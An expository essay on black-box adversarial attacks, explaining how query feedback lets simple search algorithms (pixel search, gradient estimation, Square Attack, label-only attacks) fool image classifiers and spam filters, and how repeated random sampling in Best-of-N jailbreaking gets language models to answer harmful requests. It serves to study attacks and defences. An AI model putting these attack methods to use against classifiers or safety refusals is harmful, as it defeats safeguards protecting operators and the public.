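# Query Feedback in Black-Box Attacks on AI Systems

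## The claim and the terms needed to test it

In a black-box attack on an AI system, the attacker tries to make the system fail and can send it inputs and read its replies, but cannot see its parameters or internal computations. Researchers have studied such attacks most closely on image classifiers, which assign pictures to categories such as "ostrich" or "camera lens". Several companies offer classifiers as web services. A customer uploads a picture, and the service returns a list of labels, often with a confidence score for each.

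Guo, Gardner and colleagues (2019), in *Simple Black-box Adversarial Attacks*, attacked classifiers of this kind with a program of fewer than 20 lines. The program picks one colour value of one pixel at random, raises it by a fixed small amount and submits the altered picture. If the classifier's confidence in the correct label falls, the program keeps the change. If not, it tries lowering the value by the same amount, and if that fails too, it moves on to another value and never returns to this one. It stops when another label receives the highest confidence. Nothing in the program describes what the classifier responds to in a picture. Guo and colleagues tested it against ResNet-50, a standard image-recognition network, on 1,000 ImageNet photographs that the network had classified correctly. The program changed the label of 98.6% of them, with a median of 944 submissions. They then tried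 50 pictures on Google Cloud Vision, a commercial service, and removed the top three labels from about 70% of them within 5,000 submissions each. Google then charged $7.50 for 5,000 submissions.

### Terms

The AI system under attack is the target, and each input that the attacker sends to it is a query. Feedback is whatever the attacker learns from the target's reply. The altered photographs are adversarial examples: inputs that differ only slightly from an ordinary one and that a model nevertheless gets wrong. "Slightly" needs a measure, because anyone can change a classifier's answer by swapping the whole picture. Guo and colleagues used the Euclidean length of the change (the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all the colour values) and stated the attacker's task as a minimisation under two constraints:

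minimise p(y | x + δ) subject to ‖δ‖ < ρ and queries ≤ B

Here x is the original picture, y its correct label, δ the change, p the confidence the target returns, ρ the largest change that still counts as slight, and B the attacker's query budget. Query complexity is the fewest queries an attack needs to reach a stated success rate.

Score feedback includes numbers, such as the probability of each answer. Label-only feedback gives only the final decision, such as a class name or a spam filter's "blocked" or "allowed". The pixel program needs scores because one small change seldom alters the label but often moves the confidence a little. Commercial services often fall between the two and return scores for only the few most likely labels, as *How stealthy is stealthy?* (2025) notes of computer vision. Recent papers such as *Random Logit Scaling* (2026) make the same distinction but call the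 attacks score-based and decision-based.

An attacker with white-box access knows all the target's parameters and can use them to compute the gradient, which gives, for every colour value at once, how fast the target's confidence changes as that value changes. An attacker with black-box access has to work without the gradient. Papers define black-box access differently. *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information* (Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues, 2018) defines it as the power to submit any input and receive the probabilities of all classes, and treats label-only feedback as a further restriction. In *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning* (Papernot, Jha and colleagues, 2016), the attacker receives only labels. A success rate against a black box therefore means little without a description of what the target returned.

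A surrogate model is one that the attacker controls and uses as a stand-in for the target. In a transfer attack, the attacker prepares an adversarial example on a surrogate, to which they have white-box access, and then uses that example on the target. This works to the extent that different models make the same mistakes. A blind search proposes changes at random, with no model of why any of them works. The pixel program combines a blind search with a rule for using feedback. This rule makes it an adaptive attack, which chooses each query based on earlier replies.

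### Origins

Query attacks predate their use against neural networks. Earlier work on spam filters had assumed that the spammer knows the filter perfectly. Lowd and Meek (2005), in *Adversarial Learning*, dropped that assumption and asked what a spammer could achieve by sending test messages and seeing which ones the filter blocked. In 2016, Papernot and colleagues took the question to neural networks hosted by other companies. They trained a surrogate on the labels that a target run by MetaMind gave to artificial inputs, and the target then misclassified 84.24% of the adversarial examples they had prepared on the surrogate. Later that year, Narodytska and Kasiviswanathan (2016), in *Simple Black-Box Adversarial Perturbations for Deep Networks*, searched on the target without a surrogate, first by changing random pixels and then by using the target's confidence in the correct label to guide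 the search. Brendel, Rauber and Bethge (2017), in *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks*, attacked large ImageNet networks using only the final decision. Ilyas and colleagues then designed attacks for several kinds of restricted reply, and the pixel program followed in 2019. *Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion* (2026) still describes that program's rule of keeping whatever helps as common in attacks that rely on queries.

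### What an attacker may have to work with

Guo and colleagues gave their attacker the model's scores, thousands of queries and no data beyond the picture itself. Other attackers have different combinations of these resources. *SoK* (Suya, Suri and colleagues, 2023) surveys 164 black-box attacks on image classifiers and sorts these attacks along four dimensions.

| Dimension | Levels, from least to most helpful to the attacker |
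|---|---|
| Interactive access | No queries before the final attempt; queries possible |
| Detail of the reply | Label only; scores for the k most likely labels; scores for all labels |
| Quality of the attacker's other data | No overlap with the target's training data; partial overlap; same data or same source |
| Quantity of that data | Too little to train a useful model; enough to train one |

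A malware author who cannot query the victim's detector has no interactive access. At the other extreme, the target may run in encrypted form on the attacker's hardware, where nobody counts the queries. Suya and colleagues say that ready-made public models complicate the two data dimensions. An attacker who downloads such a model may have no data and still benefit from the model's training data.

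The levels combine into 24 kinds of attacker, since the detail of the reply matters only to an attacker who can query the target. Suya and colleagues found no published attack for 12 of the 24. Only one attack, by Ilyas and colleagues, was specifically for replies with a few top scores, although many commercial services reply this way. No attack assumed a large stock of data only loosely related to the target's, which Suya and colleagues consider perhaps the most relevant case in practice.

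### The argument

Interactive access and the detail of the reply concern what the attacker gets from the target. The data is what the attacker brings. The claim at issue is that what comes from the target does nearly all the work, so that a search which understands nothing can still succeed. Set out as an argument, it has four premises:

1. Without information about the target, a search for inputs that make it fail does no better than random sampling.
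2. The target's replies carry information about where it fails.
3. A mechanical rule can turn those replies into a direction of search.
4. Nothing else that the attacker has does the main work.

Hence the target supplies the attack's competence, and cutting off the feedback defends the target.

Competence here means the margin by which an attack beats random sampling with the same number of queries. The pixel program seems to fit the argument exactly, because without the line that compares the new confidence with the old, it would only scatter random changes over a picture.

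The second half of the conclusion concerns three defences available to an operator: capping the number of queries (a rate limit), returning labels instead of scores, and installing a stateful defence, which stores earlier queries and looks for patterns across them. If the argument is sound, all three are principled, roughly because they remove what makes the attack work. Guo and colleagues took a similar view of rate limits when they wrote that attacks easily defeated by query limits pose less of a security risk than efficient ones.

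### Which premises are in dispute

Premise 1 is close to a truism if "information about the target" includes everything that could help, even the fact that the target is a neural network trained on photographs. It is open to dispute if the phrase means only the target's replies. The premise also doesn't establish how well random sampling works. Narodytska and Kasiviswanathan found that on low-resolution images, strongly changing one random pixel per trial often caused an error within a few trials, so an attacker hardly needs a direction in such cases.

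Premises 2 and 3 hold for some targets and fail for others. Lowd and Meek proved as much for spam filters with label-only feedback. Their attacker starts with one message that the filter blocks, one that it lets through, and a cost function a(x) that measures how far a message x departs from the one the spammer would like to send. Writing c(x) = 0 for a message that passes the filter c, they define the minimal adversarial cost as

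MAC(c, a) = min { a(x) : c(x) = 0 }

The attacker wants a message that gets past the filter at or near this cost. The number of queries may grow no faster than a polynomial in the number of features (such as the words that may occur in a message) and the length of the descriptions of the filter and the two starting messages.

A mechanical procedure is enough against a linear filter, which adds up a weight for each feature and blocks the message if the total passes a threshold. The attacker turns the blocked message into the permitted one by changing one feature at a time. At some point the verdict must flip, and the feature changed just before the flip must have a nonzero weight. If the features are continuous, the attacker can then measure the other weights by moving each feature until the verdict flips again, and can come within any chosen factor 1 + ε of the minimal cost.

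With yes-or-no features, the attacker cannot expect to learn as much. Lowd and Meek show that deciding whether a given feature ever affects the verdict is NP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case. Yet if all changes count equally, a routine that undoes changes one by one, or replaces two with one, still finds a message that evades the classifier with at most twice the minimum number of changes. This proves that an attacker can succeed without fully understanding the target.

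Lowd and Meek also simulated the attack on two filters they had trained on 500,000 Hotmail messages. The median run ended within 17% of the minimal cost. The median number of queries ranged from about 9,000 to 261,000, depending on the filter and the attacker's word list. These medians exclude the runs in which the attacker never found a first feature that flipped the verdict, which were 16.3% of the runs against one filter and 27.6% against the other.

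The same paper describes a target against which queries are nearly useless. Suppose a filter lets through exactly two of the 2ⁿ messages possible with n yes-or-no features. The attacker has one of the two but prefers the other. Every other query returns "blocked", however close it is to the goal, so the attacker can only guess or search exhaustively. Experiments are needed to determine how closely a neural network resembles the linear filter near an ordinary photograph, and the answer may differ between score and label-only feedback.

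Premise 4 is the most contested. In its favour, *How stealthy is stealthy?* describes transfer attacks as less effective than attacks that work on the black box directly. Against it stand several results in which the attacker's own resources save a great many queries:

- Guo and colleagues tested a second version of their program, which adds smooth low-frequency waves to the picture in place of single-pixel changes. They chose these because earlier work had found low-frequency noise more likely to mislead classifiers. The median fell from 944 queries to 582, with slightly more failures.
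- Suya and colleagues gave a random-search attack the help of four surrogates. It first tried examples prepared on the surrogates and searched only where those had failed. The average fell from 2,317 queries to 117, and both versions succeeded on every picture.
- *GreedyPixel* (2025) uses a surrogate to rank the pixels and the target's replies to decide which changes to keep.

Papernot and colleagues could not train a surrogate using only the target's replies to random noise, so they needed a heuristic for choosing which inputs to send. Together, these findings could mean that the attacks depend largely on the attacker's knowledge. But that knowledge may only reduce the number of queries in a search that would have succeeded from the replies anyway, since the plain pixel program reached a 98.6% success rate without surrogates or low-frequency waves.

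Someone who accepts all four premises may still doubt the conclusion about defence. An operator can seldom cut off feedback entirely, because customers need answers to their queries. The two halves of the conclusion also depend on premise 4 in different ways. The claim that the target supplies the competence of the attacks researchers have observed requires only that feedback accounted for most of those attacks' success. The claim that cutting off feedback protects the target also requires that the attacker have no adequate alternative, and a transfer attack needs no feedback.

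## What blind search achieves without feedback

Suppose that a fraction p of the inputs an attacker could send would make the target fail. An attacker who knows nothing else can draw inputs at random. The first success then takes 1/p draws on average, and the chance of at least one success in n draws is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

Random sampling needs almost no feedback. The attacker uses the replies only to recognise a success and stop, and a spammer who doesn't care which of ten thousand messages arrive can ignore them. Under Premise 1, a search without information about the target does no better than random sampling.

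For a given query budget, the success of random sampling depends only on p, the probability that a randomly drawn input succeeds. If one input in a million succeeds, the attacker needs a million draws on average, and a budget of 1,000 queries gives a 0.1% chance of success. If one in fifty succeeds, the attacker needs 50 draws on average, has a better than even chance of success within 35, and has about a two-in-a-billion chance of failing in all 1,000. A researcher could therefore report near-perfect success against the weaker target with an attack that learns nothing from failed queries.

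### The six-digit lock

A six-digit combination lock has a million settings, and only one opens it. If the lock gives no feedback except opening or staying shut, someone who never repeats a setting needs about 500,000 tries on average. If a display also shows the number of correct leading digits after each try, the searcher can change the first digit until the display shows at least 1, then keep that digit and move on to the next. Each digit takes at most ten tries, so the lock opens within 60, and this reduction is entirely due to the display.

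The example of a safe with ten dials, each with 100 settings, comes from Simon's *The Architecture of Complexity* (1962). Opening the safe by blind search takes fifty billion billion tries on average, but if each dial clicks at its correct setting, the average falls to 500. Simon attributed all such savings to "feedback of information from the environment", which for him included past experience with similar problems as well as the results of the current attempts. By that definition, an attacker's experience with other classifiers is also feedback, so Simon's principle supports premise 1 only when the premise is read so broadly that it is nearly trivial.

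The Tenex operating system once had the same defect as the clicking safe. *Hints for Computer System Design* (Lampson, 1983) describes its password check, which imposed a three-second delay after every wrong password to prevent rapid guessing. Tenex compared each guess with the true password one character at a time and stopped at the first mismatch. A caller could place the guess in memory so that only its first character was readable. If that character was wrong, Tenex reported a bad password. If it was right, Tenex tried to read the next character and reported a memory error instead. The caller could then move the guess along by one character and repeat the test.

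With 128 possible characters, this trick finds a password of n characters in about 64n tries on average, while blind guessing takes about 128ⁿ/2. For eight characters, that is 512 tries against 3.6 × 10¹⁶. At three seconds per try, the trick takes less than half an hour and blind guessing takes more than three billion years. The delay therefore made blind guessing impractical but did little to stop a caller who knew about the memory error.

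### The no-free-lunch theorem

The lock's display helps because a reply about one setting also gives information about untried settings. If 472910 scores 0, so does every other setting that begins with 4. Wolpert and Macready (1997), in *No Free Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, proved that no method of using replies beats any other unless inputs are connected in some way like this.

Let X be a finite set of inputs and Y a finite set of possible replies. A target is a function f from X to Y. A search algorithm a is a rule that takes the inputs tried so far, together with their replies, and picks an input not yet tried. Write d for the sequence of replies after m distinct queries. Then for any two algorithms a₁ and a₂,

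Σ P(d | f, m, a₁) = Σ P(d | f, m, a₂)

where both sums run over all possible functions f. It follows that any measure of success computed from the replies has the same average for every algorithm. The result also covers algorithms that make random choices, provided they never repeat a query. It leaves out costs other than queries, such as computing time.

If all functions are equally likely, the reply to an untried input is equally likely to be any member of Y, whatever the earlier replies were. Every sequence of m replies then has probability 1/|Y|ᵐ, regardless of how the algorithm chose its queries. Wolpert and Macready point out that, averaged over all functions, a search for a maximum does as well by going downhill as by going uphill. Likewise, if the classifier were equally likely to be any function, the pixel program would do as well by keeping the changes that raise the classifier's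 confidence as by keeping those that lower it.

The equality is between averages, so an algorithm may still beat random search on most functions. *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* (2020) explains that the wins and losses against random search balance only after weighting each by its size. An algorithm could win narrowly on many targets and lose badly on a few.

The theorem implies that detailed replies are not enough for premise 2. The target must also have structure, so that inputs that resemble each other in some way the attacker can use tend to get related replies. On the lock with the display, 900,000 settings score 0, 90,000 score 1, 9,000 score 2, and so on up to the single setting that scores 6. Suppose the manufacturer shuffles these scores at random among the million settings. The display is as detailed as before, and a 5 is as rare, but a 5 no longer means that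 the solution is close by. The searcher again needs 500,000 tries on average, and no strategy improves on that. Lowd and Meek's filter that lets through only two messages also lacks such structure, which is why their attacker could not use its verdicts.

Critics of the no-free-lunch theorem have long objected that it averages over all functions, while real targets are not random draws from that set. *When and Why Metaheuristics Researchers Can Ignore "No Free Lunch" Theorems* (2019) notes that the set is enormous and contains many functions that would never arise in practice. In *Recent Results on No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, Igel and Toussaint state that all algorithms perform equally well on average over a finite set of equally likely functions if and only if the set is closed under permutation. This means that reassigning a function's values to different inputs always yields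 a function in the set.

The open-or-shut lock meets this condition, because moving its one opening setting yields another lock of the same kind. The lock with the display does not, because shuffling its scores destroys the pattern of leading digits. Igel and Toussaint report that only a negligible share of all possible sets of problems meet the condition, and that classes of problems found in practice are unlikely to. *No-Free-Lunch Theorems in the continuum* (2014) similarly concludes that no-free-lunch theorems do not hold for functions on the real numbers, except in a few extreme cases.

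Wolpert and Macready accept that practical problems have structure, but they deny that its mere existence justifies any particular algorithm. Unless someone knows the structure and chooses an algorithm to fit it, any fit is luck. This bears on the claim that a search can succeed without any understanding of its target. The pixel program's rule works only if a change that lowers the confidence now still helps after further changes, and most possible functions lack this property. Guo and colleagues had good reason to expect it of an image classifier, and that expectation is a small piece of knowledge about the target that did not come from its replies.

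### Failures common enough to find by chance

In *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness*, Engstrom, Tran and colleagues (2017) rotated pictures by up to 30 degrees and shifted them by up to about 10% of their width and height. They tested standard classifiers for ImageNet, CIFAR-10 (small photographs) and MNIST (handwritten digits). The table gives the share of pictures that each classifier still labelled correctly under the worst transformation found.

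| Transformations tried on each picture | ImageNet | CIFAR-10 | MNIST |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76% | 93% | 99% |
| One at random | 63% | 61% | 94% |
| Ten at random | 48% | 20% | 73% |
| 200 steps along the gradient | 63% | 63% | 80% |
| All 775 on a regular grid | 31% | 3% | 26% |

Ten random tries, all chosen in advance, did more damage than 200 gradient steps by an attacker with white-box access. Engstrom and colleagues plotted the classifier's error against the angle and shift of the image and found many low peaks, with large flat regions on MNIST. An attacker who climbs from a random starting point gets stuck on one of the low peaks, while ten scattered tries have ten chances of landing somewhere better. This counts against premise 3 for this kind of change, because the obvious mechanical rule, following the gradient uphill, searched poorly even though the gradient is far more detailed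 than any reply a black-box attacker receives.

The ImageNet figures also show that p varies greatly from picture to picture. If every picture had the same chance of surviving a random transformation, ten tries would leave roughly 12% of them correctly labelled, not the observed 48%. Engstrom and colleagues found that most pictures have only a few transformations that fool the classifier, while a sizeable minority are misclassified under a fifth or more of the transformations in the grid.

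Hiding the scores would not help the operator of such a classifier, because random tries don't use them. Engstrom and colleagues made the failures rarer by training the classifiers on the worst of ten random transformations of each picture and, at test time, taking a majority vote over several randomly transformed copies. Accuracy against the full grid rose from 3% to 82% on CIFAR-10 and from 31% to 56% on ImageNet.

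An attacker can also raise p by choosing where to sample. *Procedural Noise Adversarial Examples for Black-Box Attacks on Deep Convolutional Networks* (Co, de Maupeou and colleagues, 2018) added random patterns to 5,000 ImageNet photographs, changing each colour value by at most 16 on a scale of 0 to 255. One set of patterns was uniform noise, which changes each value up or down at random. Another was Perlin noise, which film and game artists use to generate natural-looking textures. The version used in the paper has four adjustable parameters.

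The Inception v3 classifier mislabelled 22.3% of the unaltered photographs. The median pattern of uniform noise raised the error to 27.0%, and the median Perlin pattern raised it to 57.7%. When the attacker could try all 1,000 Perlin patterns on each photograph, at least one worked for 93.6% of the photographs. With 10,000 patterns of uniform noise, at least one worked for only 46.8%. For the rest, a successful pattern of uniform noise is probably rarer than one in a thousand, so a search that makes independent changes across the picture needs feedback to succeed on them.

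Both tests used the same classifier and the same limit on the size of the change, so p depends on the distribution the attacker samples from as well as on the target. Premise 1 compares a search with "random sampling" but does not specify this distribution, although the choice moved the median error by 30 percentage points. Co and colleagues chose Perlin noise after noticing that it resembles the patterns white-box attackers compute to fool a classifier on many pictures at once. An attacker who samples these textures needs no feedback from the target, but the high success rate depends on what other researchers had learned from similar networks.

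Feedback still helped in this smaller space. When Co and colleagues used earlier replies to choose the next parameters, they needed about a fifth as many queries as with random parameters, and averaged fewer than ten per successful attack. *On Procedural Adversarial Noise Attack And Defense* (2021) later reported stronger noise patterns and found that researchers had hardly discussed defences against them.

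### Repeated sampling of language models

Language models choose their words partly at random, so a model may refuse a request once and answer the same request another time. *Best-of-N Jailbreaking* (Hughes et al., 2024) found that the share of harmful requests a model answers at least once grows roughly as a power law in the number of randomly varied attempts. The paper also looked for a pattern separating successful attempts from failed ones and found none, so the search is blind in the strict sense.

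Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, measured p directly. For each query they estimated the elicitation probability, meaning the probability that a sampled output shows the unwanted behaviour. Many queries that almost always drew a refusal had a small but nonzero value. If n queries have elicitation probabilities p₁ to pₙ and each receives one reply, the chance of at least one unwanted output is

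1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − pₙ)

Most of this risk usually comes from the few queries with the largest probabilities. Jones and colleagues found that the largest probability in a sample grows predictably with sample size, with its negative logarithm shrinking as a power of the number of queries. They used this to forecast the risk at 90,000 queries from a sample of 900, and 86% of their forecasts for misuse were within a factor of ten of the true value. Most of these tests used the model's probability of producing a specific harmful text or keyword, which takes less computation to measure than the usefulness of whole answers. None of the simulated attackers adapted their queries to earlier replies.

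The share of requests that an attack breaks can keep rising with more attempts even if the attack is not improving. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (2026) treats every attempt as an independent trial whose success probability differs from request to request. Suppose that each attempt has a 1 in 50 chance of success for half of the requests and a 1 in a million chance for the other half. The first hundred attempts break most of the easy half, and after a thousand the total is only about 50%. If the probabilities instead span a continuous range, the total rises slowly for a long time as harder requests succeed.

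The exact shape of the success curve depends on how many requests are very hard. If the success probabilities follow a beta distribution, a standard family of curves between 0 and 1, the share of requests still unbroken falls as a power of the number of attempts. *Escaping Alignment* (2026) uses a log-normal distribution instead and disputes that the growth is a clean power law. It also attributes a later speed-up to the limited size of the test sets, whereas other researchers had reported it as a change of law.

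Measured values of p also depend on how the answers are judged. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026), repeating unchanged requests gave an apparent success rate of 100% when the check looked only for refusal wording. A stricter evaluation by another language model put the rate at 50%, and an informal manual review put it at 42%. Repeating a request gives the judge more chances to err, as well as the target. If a judge wrongly counts 1% of harmless answers as successes, a request repeated 100 times has a 63% chance of at least one recorded success, even if the target never gives a harmful answer. The lower figures still suggest that many refused requests have a real chance of getting a harmful answer when repeated, though the paper leaves this as a hypothesis.

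### What choosing the best of n samples can add

An attacker who receives scores can do slightly more than wait for a success, by submitting n random candidates and keeping the one with the best score. The attacker uses the scores only to choose among these candidates, not to decide what to try next.

A mathematical limit applies to how much selection can achieve. Rank all candidates by score on a scale from 0 to 1, so that a single random draw is equally likely to land anywhere on it. The best of n draws lands at rank u with density n·uⁿ⁻¹, which concentrates near 1 as n grows. The Kullback–Leibler divergence measures how far this distribution has moved from the original one. It is the average, over the selected candidates, of the logarithm of the ratio between their new probability and their old one. For the best of n draws it comes to

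ln n − (n − 1)/n

in nats, the unit that goes with natural logarithms. Ties between scores can only reduce it, and *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) proves that the formula is an upper bound in general. For n = 1,000 it gives 5.9 nats, or about 8.5 bits. Each doubling of n adds less than one further bit.

Finding the combination of the six-digit lock takes 19.9 bits of information, the base-2 logarithm of the million possible combinations. Selecting the best of 60 random settings supplies at most 4.5 bits. Someone who picks 60 settings at random in advance and uses the display to select the best will usually have only one or two leading digits right. A searcher who uses the display after each try to choose the next one is certain to open the lock within 60 tries.

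## How the target's replies become a direction of search

An attacker who keeps only the best of n random candidates wastes the replies to all the others. Combining the candidates can get far more out of the same scores, as Blum and Hardt (2015) showed in *The Ladder* for machine-learning contests of the kind Kaggle hosts. The organiser of such a contest publishes test examples but withholds their labels. Contestants submit a guess for every label and learn what share of their guesses was wrong, and a public leaderboard ranks them by this score.

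### A vote among random guesses

In Blum and Hardt's attack, the attacker submits k lists of random yes-or-no guesses without looking at the examples, and keeps the lists that get at least half of the labels right. The attacker's final submission is the majority vote of the kept lists on each label.

Suppose there are 10,000 labels and the attacker submits 400 lists of coin flips. Each list gets 5,000 labels right on average, with a standard deviation of 50. The attacker keeps the roughly 200 lists that score above half, which average about 5,040 correct guesses, so each kept list has a probability of about 0.504 of being right on any single label. When 200 such lists vote on a label, 100.8 are right on average, with a standard deviation of about 7, so the majority is right about 54.5% of the time. The final submission uses these majority votes and gets roughly 5,450 labels right. A single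 list of coin flips does as well less than once in a billion billion tries, and the best of the 400 original lists typically gets only about 5,150 right.

Blum and Hardt prove that, with a probability of at least two thirds, the attack's advantage over chance grows in proportion to √(k/n), where k is the number of submissions and n is the number of labels. This holds even if the reported scores are off by up to 1/√n, so Kaggle's rounding to five decimal places is no obstacle unless the contest has more than ten billion labels. In a simulated contest with 12,000 labels, of which 4,000 counted towards the leaderboard, the attack's accuracy rose steadily on those 4,000 but stayed at chance on the other 8,000, because the attacker had learned about the labels behind the score and nothing about the task. *The Ladder* also proposes a way of reporting scores that largely stops the attack. *Climbing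 the Kaggle Leaderboard* (2017) recommends judging contestants only on examples for which the contest never reported accuracy.

The attack works because the score is a sum with one term per label, so every label has a small effect on each list's score. When the attacker combines many lists, the effects of a given label add up, while those of the other labels mostly cancel. This is the kind of structure the no-free-lunch theorem requires.

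The majority vote uses only whether each list's score is above or below one half. An attacker can instead weight each list by how far its score lies above or below half. This also makes use of the bad lists, since a list that is wrong more often than right is evidence for the opposite guesses. In the example, the weighted vote would get about 57.9% of the labels right. Attackers use the same weighted sum of random lists, apart from a scale factor, to estimate the gradient of an image classifier.

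### Finite differences

The most direct way to estimate a gradient from scores is to measure it one colour value at a time. Let F(x) be the classifier's confidence in the correct label for picture x, and let eᵢ be the change that raises the i-th colour value by one unit and leaves the rest alone. The attacker submits the picture with that value raised slightly, submits it again with the value lowered slightly, and divides the difference in confidence by the distance between the two:

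∂F/∂xᵢ ≈ [F(x + h·eᵢ) − F(x − h·eᵢ)] / 2h

Here h is a small step. The estimate is accurate if F is smooth over that distance, but it takes two queries for each colour value. Ilyas and colleagues point out that a single gradient for a colour picture of 299 by 299 pixels would take 536,406 queries. The gradient changes as the picture does, so an attack that follows it needs a new estimate after every move. Ilyas and colleagues describe an earlier attack that used fewer queries by working through the coordinates iteratively instead of measuring them all before moving.

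### Gradients from random directions

Ilyas and colleagues changed all the colour values at once. They drew a random direction u, which is a list with one random number for each colour value, and submitted the picture shifted slightly along u and then slightly against it. If the confidence is higher at the first point, the gradient leans towards u, and if it is lower, the gradient leans away. The estimate is an average of n random directions, each weighted by the difference it made:

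ĝ = (1/2nσ) Σ [F(x + σuᵢ) − F(x − σuᵢ)] uᵢ

The sum runs over the n directions, σ is the size of the shift, and the random numbers in each uᵢ follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1.

A picture with three numbers is enough to show the calculation. Suppose that the confidence rises by 3 percentage points for every unit added to the first number, falls by 1 for every unit added to the second, and rises by 2 for every unit added to the third. The true gradient is then (3, −1, 2), which the attacker doesn't know. To keep the arithmetic simple, let the random numbers be +1 or −1. The direction (1, 1, 1) changes the confidence by 3 − 1 + 2 = 4 points per unit, and the direction (1, −1, 1) changes it by 3 + 1 + 2 = 6. The estimate is

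½ × [4 × (1, 1, 1) + 6 × (1, −1, 1)] = (5, −1, 5)

The sizes are inaccurate but the signs are right, so an attacker who wants to lower the confidence knows to lower the first and third numbers and raise the second. This took four queries, while finite differences would have taken six.

A less fortunate draw gives a worse estimate. If the second direction is (−1, 1, 1), the confidence changes by −3 − 1 + 2 = −2 points per unit, and the estimate becomes (3, 1, 1), which has the wrong sign for the second number. A step against this estimate still lowers the confidence, because the gain from the other two numbers outweighs the loss. The same holds for every draw. The product of the true gradient with the estimate, which determines whether a small step helps, is

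g·ĝ = (1/n) Σ (g·uᵢ)²

and an average of squares cannot be negative. However few directions the attacker uses, a small enough step against the estimate lowers the confidence, except in the freak case where every direction is exactly at right angles to the gradient.

### Why a poor estimate is good enough

The cosine of the angle between the estimate and the true gradient measures how good the estimate is. It is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. With n random directions and a picture of d colour values, the cosine is about √(n/(n + d)). A colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values, so 100 random directions give a cosine of only about 0.026, or an angle of 88.5 degrees. This is about ten times the typical cosine of a single random direction, which is also as likely to point the wrong way as the right one.

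Ilyas and colleagues use only the signs of the estimate and move every colour value up or down by the same amount. Each step is therefore 150,528 yes-or-no guesses, one for each colour value, much like a submission to the leaderboard. If all the colour values matter equally, about 51% of the guesses are right. Right guesses then outnumber wrong ones by about 3,100, whereas with coin flips the two counts would typically differ by about 390.

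A cosine of 0.026 means that moving along the estimate changes the confidence only 2.6% as fast as moving along the gradient. Suppose for simplicity that the gradient is the same everywhere and that a white-box attacker could change the label with one step. A black-box attacker who draws 100 new directions for each step would need about 39 steps of the same length. Each estimate takes 200 queries, so the attack would take about 7,800, compared with 301,056 to estimate one gradient by finite differences.

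Nearly all of each step goes sideways, in directions that leave the confidence unchanged. The sideways parts of different steps are independent and partly cancel, so after 39 steps they add up to a displacement of about 6. The useful parts all point the same way, so none of them cancel. The attacker therefore reaches the goal with a change about six times as long as the white-box attacker's.

Shorter steps reduce this excess but take more queries. With 1,500 steps, the final change is only about 1.4 times as long as the white-box one, but the attack uses 300,000 queries, almost exactly as many as finite differences would have needed. Random directions save queries only if the attacker can accept a change larger than the minimum. On ordinary image classifiers attackers usually can, since the smallest change that alters the label is often far below what a person would notice.

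Ilyas and colleagues used even rougher estimates. They attacked Inception v3, which takes 299-by-299-pixel pictures, and estimated each gradient from 50 sampled points. The same formula gives a cosine of about 0.01 for these estimates. Their task was also harder than the pixel program's, because the classifier had to return a specific wrong label, chosen at random. The attack succeeded on 99.2% of 1,000 pictures, with a median of 11,550 queries, or about 230 steps.

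An adapted version of the method works against targets that return a score for only the most likely label. The attacker starts from a picture that already has the desired wrong label, so that its score appears in the reply. The attack then alternates between blending in as much of the original photograph as possible while the reply still contains the desired label, and using estimated gradients to push that label's score back up. It succeeded 93.6% of the time, with a median of 49,624 queries.

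Ilyas and colleagues also tried this version on Google Cloud Vision with a photograph of skiers. Google doesn't publish a full list of the labels, and the scores don't behave like probabilities. The attack started from a photograph of a dog and ended with a picture that looked like the skiers but that the service labelled "dog" with a score of 91%. An attacker can use a score without knowing what it measures, as long as a higher value means the label is closer to ranking first.

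### Keeping only what helps

*Square Attack* (2019) describes an attack that does not estimate a gradient. It first covers the picture with random vertical stripes, which raise or lower the colour values by the largest permitted amount. It then picks a square at a random position, shifts the colours inside it to the upper or lower limit at random, and submits the result. The attack keeps the change if the scores move in the right direction and discards it otherwise. The squares get smaller as the search goes on. The pixel program also keeps only improvements, and *Square Attack* traces this kind of random search to work by Rastrigin in 1963.

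The table shows the results on three ImageNet classifiers when any wrong label counted as success and the attack could use up to 10,000 queries per picture.

| Classifier | Failure rate | Mean queries | Median queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inception v3 | 0.3% | 197 | 24 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.0% | 73 | 11 |
| VGG-16 | 0.0% | 31 | 1 |

These numbers are not directly comparable with the 11,550 queries of Ilyas and colleagues, who needed a specific wrong label. They are also not comparable with the pixel program's median of 944, because Guo and colleagues limited the overall length of the change, while *Square Attack* limits the change to each colour value. A median of 1 means that at least half of the pictures fooled VGG-16 on the first query, before the attacker had received any feedback. On those pictures, the attack was a single random draw from a distribution in which successes are common, as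 with the Perlin patterns of Co and colleagues.

Feedback mattered more for the remaining pictures and for the other two classifiers. *Square Attack* also reports a version for one classifier that replaces the squares with unstructured random changes. This version needed 401 queries on average, compared with 73 with squares. Squares need fewer queries because they draw on the designers' knowledge of image classifiers, but the rule of keeping improvements also worked with unstructured changes.

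The rule produces a direction much as the leaderboard vote does. If the changes are small, about half of all random directions lower the confidence. Those directions are, on average, slightly closer to the direction of steepest descent, just as the lists that scored above half are slightly closer to the true labels. An attacker who keeps them and drops the rest therefore moves downhill on average, using only one bit of each reply, which is whether the confidence fell.

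This explanation doesn't cover the early stages of the Square Attack, whose changes are as large as the limit allows. The slope of the confidence at the current picture may be a poor predictor of the effect of repainting a large square. In these stages, the attack depends on helpful squares usually remaining helpful after later squares change other parts of the picture.

### When the target returns only labels

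With label-only feedback, most small changes to a picture don't change the reply, so Ilyas and colleagues built a substitute for the missing score. They added slight random noise to the current picture 50 times and recorded how often it kept the desired label. Noise almost never changes the label when the picture is deep inside the label's region but often does near the edge, so this frequency rises and falls roughly as a confidence score would. The attacker can then estimate its gradient with the same formula as before.

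The attack uses 50 queries to reconstruct each score. It succeeded on 90% of 100 pictures with a median of 2.7 million queries, 54 times the median for targets that return the top label's score. Hiding the score therefore multiplied this attack's median query count by roughly the number of queries needed to reconstruct each score.

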